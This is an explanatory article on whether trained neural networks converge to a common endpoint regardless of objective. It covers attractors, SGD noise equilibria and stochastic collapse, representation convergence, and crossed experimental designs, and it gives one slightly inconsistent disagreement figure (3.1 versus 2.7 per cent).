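# Testing whether trained neural networks converge to the same endpoint whatever their objective

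## What would it mean for training to end in the same place whatever the objective?

Neural networks are the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, from image classifiers to chatbots. A training procedure shapes their behaviour by repeatedly adjusting a large set of numbers until the network does well on examples. Networks trained separately often end up alike in some respect. This may be because training leads to the same endpoint whatever the objective, or because the networks had something in common, such as a task, a body of data, a design or a starting point.

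### How training works

A network turns an input (such as the pixels of a photograph) into an output (such as the label "cat") through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that determine this arithmetic are the network's weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The architecture is the plan of the layers, including their number, their width and how they connect. Training also needs a loss, which is a score for how badly the network is doing. The objective is the loss together with the labels or task it scores. Systems that learn by trial and error are trained to raise a reward instead of lowering a loss, but the reward plays the same role.

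Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η × (slope of the loss at w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Usually the computer estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. The weights normally start at random values. A number called the random seed fixes these initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed differ only by chance.

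In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) sort these ingredients into architecture, data, task and learning rule, with the initial weights included in the learning rule. They point out that researchers can record all of it, down to every weight and gradient at every step, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. This access helps in studying endpoints because an experimenter can change one ingredient, hold the others fixed, and see whether the endpoint changes.

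### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a state that a process settles into from many starting points. The term comes from the study of dynamical systems, where mathematicians repeatedly apply the same rule to a state and study where it goes. Training fits this description reasonably well, with the full list of weights as the state and one update as the rule.

In his lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion*, the mathematician John Milnor first defines the basin of attraction of a set A. A starting point lies in the basin if, for any boundary around A, however tight, the state eventually moves inside the boundary and stays there. Complexity Explorer's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares this with a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point. For A to count as attracting, the rule must map A onto itself, states that start close enough to A must stay close,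 and every state in some region around A must lie in the basin. Definitions of "attractor" itself vary, but most also require that no part of A be superfluous.

One of Milnor's examples is the rule that replaces x with x²(3 − 2x). Starting from 0.4, the values fall to 0.352, then 0.284, and continue toward 0. Starting from 0.6, they rise to 0.648, then 0.716, and continue toward 1. Between 0 and 1, only 0.5 stays where it is. The rule has two attractors, 0 and 1, and the starting point determines which one the values approach, much as a random seed might determine which of two kinds of network training produces.

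The three conditions are independent of each other. Milnor gives a rule on a circle under which every starting point ends up at the same spot, yet a point just past that spot travels all the way round before it comes back. So a researcher who finds that many runs finish together still needs a separate test to show that a finished network would stay close to its endpoint after a small push.

Training also differs from the mathematical picture because it stops after a finite number of steps and each step uses a different batch of data. A network may therefore still be changing when training stops, so its endpoint, meaning the state of some stated property at that moment, need not be an attractor. The word "attractor" also doesn't imply a force. Milnor recalls that a group of evolutionary biologists objected to the word because to them it suggested a purpose steering the process, and he replies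 that it only describes where typical paths go.

Writers on AI often use "attractor" more loosely, for whatever models tend to end up doing. Anthropic's welfare assessment of its model Claude Opus 4 has a section headed 'The "spiritual bliss" attractor state'. Jake Eaton, interviewing Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, said that after enough turns, two Claudes in conversation seem to converge on something that sounds like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar conversations in models from several companies, with four models reaching the spiritual phases within the first half of the dialogue and staying there. The models' weights stay fixed during these conversations, so the finding doesn't show where training leads.

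In *FlowGenesis*, Kazanskii (2026) studies networks that add and remove their own neurons as they learn. He calls the result "attractor-like" when the final number of neurons depends less on the starting number. This definition covers different starting points but doesn't require a network to return to its final size after a disturbance.

### Four levels of comparison

Whether two networks have ended in the same place depends on what we compare. Comparing their weights is the strictest test, but also the easiest to misread, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering the units of a hidden layer along with their connections does not change what the network computes, and a layer of 128 units has more than 10²¹⁵ possible orderings.

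A network's representations are the patterns of internal activations it produces for its inputs. Researchers compare them using scores that ignore the order of units, such as CKA (centred kernel alignment), which runs from 0 to 1. Simon and colleagues review evidence that representations grow more alike as models get larger and better, but they add that this apparent convergence depends on which score is used.

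The next level is outputs on familiar inputs, which is where most people judge a network. The last is off-distribution behaviour, meaning what a network does on inputs unlike its training data. Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass. One network may come to rely on the animal's shape and another on the green background. Both label every familiar photograph correctly, but they will differ on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The loss never included such a photograph, so training doesn't force the two networks to agree on it.

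Two networks can reach nearly the same accuracy while differing in their representations and in their answers to individual inputs. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same batches in the same order. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and both were at least 97 per cent. In these 16 pairs, however, the networks' representations fell short of perfect CKA agreement by 0.139 on average, and their answers differed on about 3.1 per cent of the images.

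Disagreement on 2.7 per cent of images is high for networks this accurate. Two networks that each misread 1.5 per cent of images can disagree on anywhere from none, if they make the same mistakes, to about 3 per cent, if they misread entirely different images. At the end of the common training, Mutlu's networks averaged roughly 98.5 per cent accuracy, so their disagreement was near the top of that range, which means they made mostly different mistakes.

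However, the representations still contained everything needed for the task. Mutlu froze them and trained new, very simple classifiers on top. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers performed within half a percentage point of each other. So these networks converged in accuracy and in the class information available to a simple classifier, but not in overall internal geometry. The study used one small architecture and one easy dataset, so its numbers may not carry over to larger systems, but it shows that a claim of convergence means very little unless it specifies which property converged.

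### Independence from the seed and from the objective

The claim that training ends in the same place whatever the random seed is different from the claim that it does so whatever the objective, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. People often confuse them because both sound like "training always ends here".

*Neural Expansion* (2026) found that networks trained from different seeds closely agreed on a geometrical statistic called "ray coverage", a percentage computed over pairs of same-class images. Among untrained networks of the simpler of two designs, ray coverage ranged from 13 to 99.96 per cent. After training with five different seeds, it lay between 88.82 and 89.02 per cent. Changing the optimiser, the variant of gradient descent used, moved it a little more, to between 89.04 and 93.03 per cent. But every network was trained to classify the same handwritten digits,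 and only the seed and optimiser varied, so the comparison cannot show how a different objective would affect ray coverage.

Kazanskii varied the task as well as the number of neurons each network started with. Networks of different initial sizes approached similar final sizes when trained on the same dataset, but those final sizes depended on the dataset.

*Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake speech, reports the reverse pattern. It compared eight training objectives on one architecture, with three seeds each, and measured error on five collections of recordings. Depending on the collection, the error rate typically had a standard deviation of 0.064 to 0.117 across seeds, while the averages for the eight objectives differed by only 0.013 to 0.056. One objective gave an error of 0.307 with one seed, which looked 12 per cent better than the standard objective,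 and 0.575 with another, the worst of all 24 runs.

That error rate may still depend on the objective. Averages over three such noisy runs would vary by roughly 0.04 to 0.07 by chance alone, so a moderate effect of the objective could go undetected. The objectives were also similar to each other, and at least one was almost identical to the standard one.

The distance between the objectives also matters for a mathematical reason. An attractor belongs to a particular rule, and changing the objective changes the rule. An endpoint is therefore objective-independent only if several different rules share an attractor, at least in the property under study. Milnor proves that a sufficiently small change to a rule leaves a compact attracting set close to where it was; the set may shrink, but it cannot vanish or spread far. A slight change of objective will therefore tend to leave the endpoint nearly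 in place whether or not the claim is true, so only a large change tests the claim.

### A worked example with one weight

A model with a single weight w is enough to show how the two kinds of independence come apart. Let training minimise

c(w − a)² + λw²

The target a is the value that the objective rewards, and c is the pressure towards it. The second term pulls w towards zero with strength λ, and it does so regardless of the target. The minimum lies where the slope is zero:

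2c(w − a) + 2λw = 0, which gives w* = ca/(c + λ)

With λ = 1 and two opposed objectives, a = +4 and a = −4, the endpoints are as follows.

| Pressure c | Endpoint for a = +4 | Endpoint for a = −4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.6 | −3.6 | 7.2 |

The formula for w* does not include the starting point. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between w and w* by 1 − 2η(c + λ), and for any positive learning rate below 1/(c + λ) this distance shrinks toward zero. With c = 1, λ = 1, a = +4 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.6. Runs that start at 10 and −10 reach 2.05 and 1.93 after ten steps, and both are at 2.00 after twenty. If the weight is then moved away, further training returns it to the same value, so the endpoint is an attractor whose basin is the entire number line.

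An experimenter who kept the target at +4 could repeat this with a thousand seeds and get 2 every time, but a single run with the target at −4 would end at −2. Agreement across seeds, even with a perfect return after every push, therefore can't show whether the endpoint depends on the objective.

Whether two endpoints count as the same also depends on the margin allowed and the property compared. If endpoints within one unit of each other count as the same, the weight is independent of the objective at c = 0.1 but depends on it at c = 1. If we compare only the size of w and ignore its sign, both targets give the same value at every pressure, and we would need to try a target of +8 to find that the size depends on the objective too.

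Raising c moves the endpoints further apart because λ stays fixed. Training for more steps would not separate them, since a run that has converged stops moving. With too few steps, a run's position still depends on where it started. After one step, for example, the runs that started at 10 and −10 are at 6.8 and −5.2.

The pull towards zero is a standard part of machine learning, where it is called weight decay. The *Weight Decay* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* shows that, with plain gradient descent, adding the penalty to the loss gives the same result as shrinking every weight slightly at each step. We can therefore count the pull as part of the learning rule rather than the objective. For linear models with many weights, the chapter derives the same fraction, μ/(μ + λ), where μ measures how much the training inputs vary along a given direction. In its demonstration with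 200 weights and λ = 1/3, the trained model keeps between about a tenth and about nine tenths of the value that the data alone would have given it, depending on the direction. How far the objective decides the endpoint therefore varies by direction, even in a model this simple.

### Why the answer matters

If some property of a network has a fixed endpoint, changing the objective will have little effect on it. Early interventions will also have little effect, because later training will undo them. Developers who dislike the endpoint would have to find and change whatever determines it (λ in the example). If the property is contingent, small choices such as the seed, the order of the tasks or a correction in the first week of training may decide what the finished system is like. AI alignment researchers debate this sensitivity, which they call path dependence.

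Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI should be able to predict the outcome of training, intervene while it is under way, and eventually design it. If training ended in the same place whatever the objective, its outcome would be easy to predict but hard to change. In their example of intervention, a model is starting to memorise sensitive material, and developers could change the data before the memorisation sets in. This would work only if memorisation at that stage still depends on the data to come.

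Contingency is also a problem for safety testing, because results from one trained model may not hold for the next model trained with the same recipe. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the differences between seeds as noise. This is harmless when the runs scatter tightly around one endpoint, but it can be badly misleading when there are two. For example, under Milnor's rule with attractors at 0 and 1, starting points spread evenly between them give an average result of 0.5, even though practically no run ends there.

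## What could pull networks to a common endpoint apart from the objective?

If two networks learn different objectives and still end up alike, the similarity must come from something else they share. Besides the task, Simon and colleagues distinguish three ingredients: the architecture, the data and the learning rule, which includes the random choice of batches, any penalty on the weights and the starting weights. Each is a possible cause that a particular change to the set-up should expose.

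| Possible cause | Intervention | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from random batches, acting on symmetries of the network | Train on all the data at every step, or change the learning rate or batch size | Without the noise, runs keep traces of their different starts |
| A penalty such as weight decay | Set the penalty to zero, or vary its strength | The endpoint moves with the penalty |
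| Architecture | Rewire the same units, or change the depth or activation function | Endpoints agree within a design but differ between designs |
| Initialisation | Start from weights of very different sizes | Endpoints differ between starting recipes |
| Shared data | Transform the inputs, or use unrelated inputs | The likeness fades as the inputs diverge |

These interventions each change more than one thing. New labels change both the objective and how noisy the gradients are. A larger batch reduces the noise but also means fewer steps per pass through the data. Two causes can also lead to the same endpoint, so removing one may have no visible effect.

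Noise can pull runs to a common endpoint when a network has a symmetry, meaning a way of changing the weights that leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Noise is the least obvious candidate because we usually expect it to spread runs apart.

### Noise in a model with two weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, computes each update from a small random batch of the training set, while full-batch descent uses the whole set every time. A model with two weights, u and w, and output uwx for an input x is enough to show how the two methods' endpoints differ. Multiplying u by a number and dividing w by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all fit the data equally well.

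Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product uw. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to u is gw and the slope with respect to w is gu. One step with learning rate η therefore gives

u ← u − ηgw and w ← w − ηgu

If we square both and subtract, the terms containing 2ηguw cancel:

new (u² − w²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (u² − w²)

The imbalance between the weights, u² − w², shrinks because each step adds η²g²w² to u² and η²g²u² to w², so the smaller weight gains more. The sign of g makes no difference, so random steps up and down all reduce the imbalance, even though their effects on the product may cancel. With η = 0.1 and g² = 1, the imbalance falls by 1 per cent a step, halves in about 69 steps and drops to a thousandth of its initial size in about 690.

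Suppose x is always 1, the labels are 0.5 and 1.5 equally often, and the loss is the squared error. The loss is lowest when the product of u and w is 1. Full-batch descent from u = 2 and w = 0.2 brings the product to 1 within a few steps. The average of g over both labels is then zero, so the weights stop at about u = 2.04 and w = 0.49. The imbalance falls only slightly, from 3.96 to 3.90. If the starting values of u and w are swapped, their final values are swapped too.

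SGD with one example at a time, by contrast, keeps shrinking the imbalance even when the product is exactly 1. The next label is half a unit above or below the product, so g is either −1 or +1 and g² is still 1. (The product also fluctuates, which makes g² slightly larger on average and the decay slightly faster.) Eventually both runs fluctuate around u = w = 1, and you can no longer tell from the weights whether u or w started larger.

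If we change the labels so that they average 2, the weights settle around 1.41 each. If the labels average −1, the weights have equal sizes and opposite signs. So even in a model with only two numbers, the product's endpoint depends on the objective, while the imbalance goes to zero regardless. If someone then doubles u and halves w, SGD brings the imbalance back to zero.

The imbalance shrinks only while the noise persists. With error-free labels, the model can fit every example exactly, and then g is zero on each of them and the imbalance stops changing. Shrinking can also be slow. At η = 0.001, the imbalance takes about 690,000 steps to halve instead of 69, so a run could reach a low loss and stop long before it had lost its starting imbalance.

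Weight decay can also balance the weights. Adding γ(u² + w²) to the loss changes the factor that multiplies the imbalance at each step to (1 − 2ηγ)² − η²g². With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.025, the imbalance shrinks by about 1 per cent a step even without noise. Finding balanced weights in a trained network therefore doesn't show that noise balanced them. The penalty can be detected because it pulls the fit away from the target, here from 1 to 0.975, as in the earlier one-weight example. But the surest way to rule out its influence is to train without it.

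*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) derives this decay in continuous time and names it the law of balance. It also compares three ways of training the two-weight model. Full-batch descent kept the initial imbalance, and SGD removed it. When random Gaussian noise was added to the weights during full-batch descent, the imbalance wandered further and further from zero, so not all noise removes the imbalance. Batch noise is multiplied by w before it reaches u and by u before it reaches w, whereas the added noise disturbed both weights equally.

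### Noise equilibria in larger networks

In a network with many weights, SGD balances the noise in the gradients rather than the sizes of the weights. Ziyin and colleagues checked this in 2023 on a network with 20 inputs and 200 hidden units, using ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. The weights of the two layers ended up roughly equal in size, while the gradient-noise terms balanced almost exactly.

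Their analysis also shows that noise doesn't remove all dependence on the starting weights. When the outputs of several models are added up, and each model multiplies two weights together, SGD balances the weights within each model. The ratio between any two models' contributions can shift during this balancing, but then stays fixed at a value that depends on the starting weights. If each model multiplies three or more weights, the contributions become equal in size instead, so adding a layer changes which details of the start survive.

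A year later, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) proved the general theorem in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. It covers any symmetry that stretches some combinations of weights and, in many cases, shrinks others. Each such symmetry has a quantity like u² − w² that full-batch descent conserves if its steps are infinitely small, but that drifts under SGD. The theorem states that each line of equally good solutions has, except in special cases, exactly one point where the drift stops, and that the drift runs towards this point from either side. The paper calls this point a noise equilibrium.

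The equilibrium can lie at infinity. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel any overall scaling of the weights before them. Each noisy step then slightly increases the norm of those weights, which grows without limit unless weight decay counteracts it.

In networks with several outputs, the equilibrium also depends on the labels. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, each output should reproduce one input, and all inputs and label errors have variance 1. Without a penalty, the balance condition of Ziyin and colleagues gives each hidden unit an incoming weight of 1, up to a rotation of the hidden layer. If the second label and its error are doubled, the same condition gives incoming weights of 0.80 and 1.59, and the outgoing weights no longer equal them. A very small weight decay without noise would give 1 and 1.41. Labels are part of the objective,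 so this endpoint depends on the objective, though not on the starting weights. The simple result for u² − w² depended on the model having a single output.

The same example suggests a way to separate the effects of noise and weight decay, which should lead to different endpoints when some labels are noisier than others. In the 2024 study's experiments with two-layer linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, full-batch descent with weight decay always equalised the sizes of the layers, while SGD did so only when the noise was even across directions.

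Other runs tested the effect of the initial weights. From identical initial weights, SGD reached the predicted balance, while full-batch descent ended more than ten times further from it. With Xavier and Kaiming initialization, two standard ways of setting the initial weights, SGD reached the same steepness of the loss around the solution, although the two began at different values. When a small nonlinear network with 40 inputs learned to reproduce its input, SGD produced roughly the representation that the linear theory predicts, while full-batch descent produced a quite different one.

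These experiments vary noise and initialisation cleanly, but they use small networks and artificial tasks. The theorem requires an exact symmetry and gradient noise that doesn't vanish. Large language models have at least some of the right symmetries. Their attention layers set how much each word draws on the others, and two of the weight matrices in those layers act only through their product. Ziyin and colleagues argue that these models also keep their gradient noise, because there is too much text for them to fit perfectly. This makes the mechanism plausible at large scale, but it doesn't show whether a real training run lasts long enough to reach the equilibrium.

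Noise may not be the root cause, however. In the two-weight derivation, full-batch steps also shrink the imbalance while g is nonzero, and only infinitely small steps would conserve it exactly. According to the 2024 paper, the finite step size is arguably the essential factor, though in practice models reached equilibrium much more easily with SGD. An experiment that varies only the batch size would therefore miss part of the effect.

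### Collapse onto simpler subnetworks

Noise can also remove parts of a network. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from invariant sets, which are sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once inside. If two units in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every example gives them identical updates, so they stay identical. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, most common activation functions pass no signal through it in either direction, so it stays dead. A single hidden layer of 100 units has 4,950 possible pairs of identical units and 100 possible dead units. These sets come from the architecture and exist whatever the objective.

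Chen and colleagues illustrate how SGD can be drawn into an invariant set using a single weight θ and the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has two minima at ±√μ and a hump between them at zero. The slope pushes θ away from the hump. If the noise is proportional to θ, as it roughly is near an invariant set, random gains and losses compound and tend to shrink the weight. For example, a rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original. If ζ is the strength of the noise, θ collapses to zero once ζ²/2 exceeds μ. With μ = 1, any noise above about 1.41 keeps the weight at zero, whereas full-batch descent would move away from zero after the slightest push.

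So the architecture supplies a list of possible endpoints, and the objective still has a say in which of them training reaches. In their analysis of a single unit, collapse occurs when the noise outweighs a measure of how strongly the inputs predict the labels. A unit that carries a strong signal survives. In a linear network that learns from a noisy teacher network, SGD likewise never learns the teacher's weakest patterns. (Stochastic collapse is unrelated to neural collapse, a regular arrangement that classifiers tend to develop in their last layer.)

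To look for this in practical networks, Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on standard sets of small photographs. They replaced ReLU with a similar function, GELU, to avoid ReLU's extra symmetries. After training, several layers contained large clusters of units with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates typically left fewer independent units. Training longer at a high learning rate also reduced the number, even after the loss had stopped improving. The networks trained longer in this way then scored better on new images once the learning rate was lowered.

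The batch size result fits the theory less well. In the theory, noise grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size, so smaller batches should act like a higher learning rate, but changing the batch size shifted the number of independent units in complicated ways. The experiments show that units merge and that the learning rate matters. They leave some doubt about whether batch noise is the reason, because the learning rate affects training in other ways too. Both networks were trained to classify images, so the study didn't test whether they would lose the same units under another objective.

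*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) tracks how units merge during training in two architectures, a flat layer and a binary tree, built from the same units and each trained with 32 seeds. With 32 units, the tree merged into a single cluster in 47 per cent of seeds, partly through sudden mergers of whole half-trees. In the flat layer, units joined clusters one at a time, and merging stopped at two clusters. The wiring therefore affected both how the units merged and the endpoint they reached. However, both designs used weight decay, which draws units together and set the pace of the mergers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of noise.

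In another of their small simulations, changing the task at step 3,000 made merged units separate again. This matters more than the mergers do for whether the endpoint depends on the objective, because it means a merged state can attract the weights under one task and repel them under the next.

Most large models are trained with Adam or AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight, rather than plain SGD. Ramachandran and Sra give conditions under which merged units would stay trapped under these optimisers too. They measured the conditions in a small Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) as it learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. The trapping condition held at 50 to 62 per cent of the checkpoints, and recurring instabilities restarted the merging. This is weak support for a lasting attractor, and it comes from a single small network.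 They leave large-scale training to future work.

### Entropic forces and similar representations

Batch noise might also explain why separately trained networks develop similar representations. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, begin by replacing SGD, which takes finite and noisy steps, with smooth descent on a modified loss. To a first approximation, this loss is

average loss + γ × (sum of squared weights) + (η/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradient)

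The last term plays the role of entropy in physics, and they call its pull on the weights an entropic force. In the two-weight model, the squared length of the gradient is g²(u² + w²). The sum u² + w² is about 4.4 where full-batch descent stopped, at 2.04 and 0.49. It is 2 at u = w = 1, the lowest possible value when uw = 1. Minimising this term therefore leads to the same balanced weights as the step-by-step derivation.

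The theorem covers two deep linear networks with different depths and widths, each with its own fixed layers before and after the part that learns. The networks receive the same labels, but their inputs go through different reversible linear transformations. At the lowest point of the modified loss, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, apart from rotation and overall scale, so the CKA between any such pair of layers would be exactly 1.

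The average loss alone doesn't explain convergence to a common endpoint. Multiplying a layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the outputs unchanged but can distort the hidden representation. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, stress that almost all minima of the ordinary loss are distorted in this way. The title refers to a 2024 conjecture by Huh and colleagues that the representations of large models grow more alike as the models improve. Huh and colleagues suggested larger capacity, a preference for simple solutions and training on many tasks as possible reasons. The entropic explanation uses none of these, because it compares minima that all compute the same function.

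The proof assumes linear layers, label errors that are independent of the input, no weight decay and a vanishingly small learning rate. It locates the minimum of the modified loss but doesn't prove that SGD reaches it. The networks no longer match perfectly if any of several assumptions fails. With infinitely small steps, they keep traces of their initial weights. If training stalls before the minimum, or if the minimum is too steep for the step size, they never reach the common representation. Weight decay favours a different balance, in which the hidden layers depend on the form in which each network received the inputs. Since practical training usually includes weight decay, we should expect at best a compromise between the two balances.

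The match depends on the data too. It is no longer perfect if each network's inputs contain features that the other's lack and the labels depend on those features. Ziyin and Chuang also cite an experiment in which models trained on completely unrelated data showed no alignment. Noise may remove differences that come from the networks' starting points or their views of the data, but it can't make up for a lack of shared content in the data.

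To test the theorem, Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on handwritten digits after applying random transformations to the inputs. Every pair of layers became aligned in both the linear and nonlinear versions. The layers aligned much less with the raw inputs, so they were not simply preserving a similarity already in the images. In a separate experiment, weight decay prevented the universal alignment, as the theory predicts.

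The evidence from larger models is much weaker. Two image models of different sizes, both trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, had clearly similar layers. But they shared their data and a family of architectures, and nobody varied the noise, so several of the causes listed in the table at the start would explain the result equally well. For real models in general, Ziyin and Chuang put alignment at around 0.2, far below the 1 of the idealised networks. They treat the perfect case as a reference point for studying departures from it. With a gap this large, though, we may learn more about real networks from the departures than from the reference point.

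Even in the ideal case, the common representation depends on the objective. Ziyin and Chuang show that a reversible transformation of the labels changes the hidden layers, although the same kind of transformation of the inputs does not. In the network with two outputs, for example, doubling one label doubled the weight of one input relative to the other. This is a mild change of objective, since the new labels contain exactly the same information as the old ones, and a different task would normally change far more. Ziyin and Chuang leave open whether some other learning algorithm could produce representations that are also independent of the labels. They also note that experiments have yet to confirm the effect of transforming the labels. A small first test could train two linear networks on the same inputs, transform the labels of one, and measure whether their CKA falls by the predicted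 amount.

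## How should an experiment separate convergence from dependence on training?

Comparing one network trained on each set of labels can't separate the effect of the labels from chance, because even two runs with the same labels rarely end up exactly alike. It also can't show whether the labels would have the same effect in another architecture. To answer both questions, researchers need a crossed design, in which they train every architecture with every objective and repeat each combination with several random seeds.

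### The crossed design and its model

Statisticians call each combination of an objective and an architecture a cell. An experiment with two objectives, two architectures and six seeds per cell has four cells and 24 runs. Researchers choose one property in advance and measure it the same way at the end of every run.

The property has to make sense under every objective, which rules out accuracy if the networks learn different tasks. In the earlier example of cows on grass and on beaches, the training photographs could show every animal on every background, with one objective rewarding the network for naming the animal and the other for naming the background. For each test photograph, the researchers could check whether the network's representation is closer to its representation of the same animal on another background or of another animal on the same background. The share of photographs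 closer to the same animal is a score from 0 to 1 that means the same thing for both kinds of network.

The score y of each run is then a sum of six terms:

y = mean + objective + architecture + interaction + seed within cell + measurement error

The mean is the average over all cells. The objective term is how much an objective shifts the score, averaged over architectures, and the architecture term is how much an architecture shifts it, averaged over objectives. The interaction is what remains of a cell's average after subtracting these three terms, so it is large when an objective's effect differs between architectures. The seed term is the difference between a run's score and its cell's average. Measurement error is the part of the score that would change if someone tested the same trained network on other photographs.

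The hypotheses about endpoints differ in which terms they expect to be large.

| Hypothesis | Objective | Architecture | Interaction | Seed within cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs share one endpoint | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Small |
| The architecture sets the endpoint | Near zero | Large | Near zero | Small |
| The objective sets the endpoint | Large | Near zero | Near zero | Small |
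| The objective's effect depends on the architecture | Any size | Any size | Large | Small |
| Chance selects among several endpoints | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Large |

None of them predicts anything about measurement error, which only has to be small enough for the other terms to show.

Under the first two hypotheses, the endpoint doesn't depend on the objective. To show this, an experiment must find that both the objective term and the interaction between objective and architecture are small. Suppose training to name the animal gave a score of 0.8 in one architecture and 0.2 in the other, while training to name the background gave the reverse. Both objectives would average 0.5, so the objective term would be zero even though the objective changes the endpoint in each architecture.

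*SIFT* (2026), a study of methods for checking the written reasoning of language models, used a crossed design to find the source of an improvement. It combined two architectures with two training objectives, with and without averaging over four seeds. The new objective added 0.03 to the score in each of two comparisons that held the architecture and the averaging fixed. Averaging over seeds accounted for half of the total gain of 0.08, and the new architecture for only an eighth. Someone comparing only the simplest and most elaborate systems could easily have credited the whole gain to the architecture. *DECoVaC* (2019) had already proposed a more detailed model for machine learning, with further terms for the optimiser, its settings and reruns.

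The seed term covers several sources of randomness. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated three of them: the initial weights, the order of the examples and the random alterations to the training images. In runs of 32 or more passes through the data, varying any one of the three produced about as much variation as varying all of them. Fixing the initial weights therefore does little to reduce the seed term if the order of the examples still varies.

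To measure the last term, researchers have to test the same finished network more than once. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of agent (programs that choose actions) to find and pick up a red ball on a small grid, using 30 seeds for each kind, then tested every finished agent three more times with its weights unchanged. Chance in the test episodes produced 76 per cent of the variation between seeds in the yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points in the final success rate, whereas detecting the same gap with the yes-or-no verdict would have required about a hundred.

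### Three invented results

The numbers in this table are invented. They are average scores for architectures A and B in the animal-and-background experiment, with six seeds per cell.

| Case | Name animal, A | Name animal, B | Name background, A | Name background, B | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
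| Third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

In the first case, networks that learned to name backgrounds still group photographs by animal, almost as strongly as networks that learned to name animals. Changing the objective shifts the average score by 0.01, changing the architecture shifts it by 0.02, and the interaction between the two is zero. A score of about 0.8 is therefore a candidate attractor, pending the controls and a test of whether networks return to it after being perturbed.

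In the second case, switching objectives changes the average score by 0.62. A researcher who had used only the first objective would have seen the same 12 scores as in the first case. There is also a small interaction between architecture and objective. Switching from A to B raises the score by 0.02 under one objective and lowers it by 0.02 under the other, so the two architectures have equal averages.

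In the third case, three runs in every cell end near 0.05 and three near 0.95. Every cell averages 0.5, so the objective, architecture and interaction terms are all zero, and the runs appear to converge better than in the first case if you look only at the averages. Only the spread between seeds reveals the problem. The standard deviation is 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.55 for six scores between 0 and 1. A plot of the individual runs would show the two groups.

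In this third case, the endpoint depends on chance, but the objective might still affect how likely each endpoint is. Under each objective, 6 of 12 runs end near 0.95. With so few runs, the true probability of ending there could differ between objectives by about 40 percentage points.

### Controls

Even the pattern in the first case could arise without an attractor. Networks might group photographs by animal before any training, because of their wiring or the photographs themselves. The researchers should therefore measure untrained networks of both architectures. If these also score about 0.8, training hasn't changed the score. The networks in *Neural Expansion* passed this kind of check, since their ray coverage varied widely before training and hardly at all afterwards. Similarity scores between networks need a null baseline for the same reason.

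The objectives should also include one that works directly against the supposed attractor. Naming backgrounds is only a mild test, since a network can do it and still group photographs by animal. A harder test would penalise grouping by animal. The researchers would also have to confirm that the networks had learned what this objective rewards. Otherwise the endpoints might match only because the objectives had little influence, as in the one-weight example at low pressure.

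Both objectives use the same photographs, so the similarity may come from the data. Repeating the experiment with different images adds a third factor and raises the number of runs from 24 to 48, but shows whether the objective matters more for some data than for others.

Finally, the experiment needs a change known to matter. The researchers could train some networks on photographs with the animals cut out. If the score still stays at 0.8, the measurement is probably too insensitive to detect an effect of the objective.

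Changing the architecture can introduce other differences too. In Reveron-Fonseca's first comparison, agents with a memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than agents without one. But the agents with memory were also almost four times larger, and they could keep track of time, which helped because each episode had a time limit and the reward shrank as time passed. A further experiment on new maps showed that most of the apparent effect of memory came from knowing the time. Enlarging the agents without memory brought no measurable benefit, but when they also received the current time step as an input, they came within 3.3 points of the agents with memory.

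### Why "no significant difference" is not convergence

A small or noisy experiment will usually find no significant difference between two methods even when the true difference is large. Researchers often report such a result as evidence that the methods perform equally well, but it doesn't show that. In the third invented case, the observed difference between the objectives is zero, but its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 0.35, so the objective could still shift the average by a third of the whole scale.

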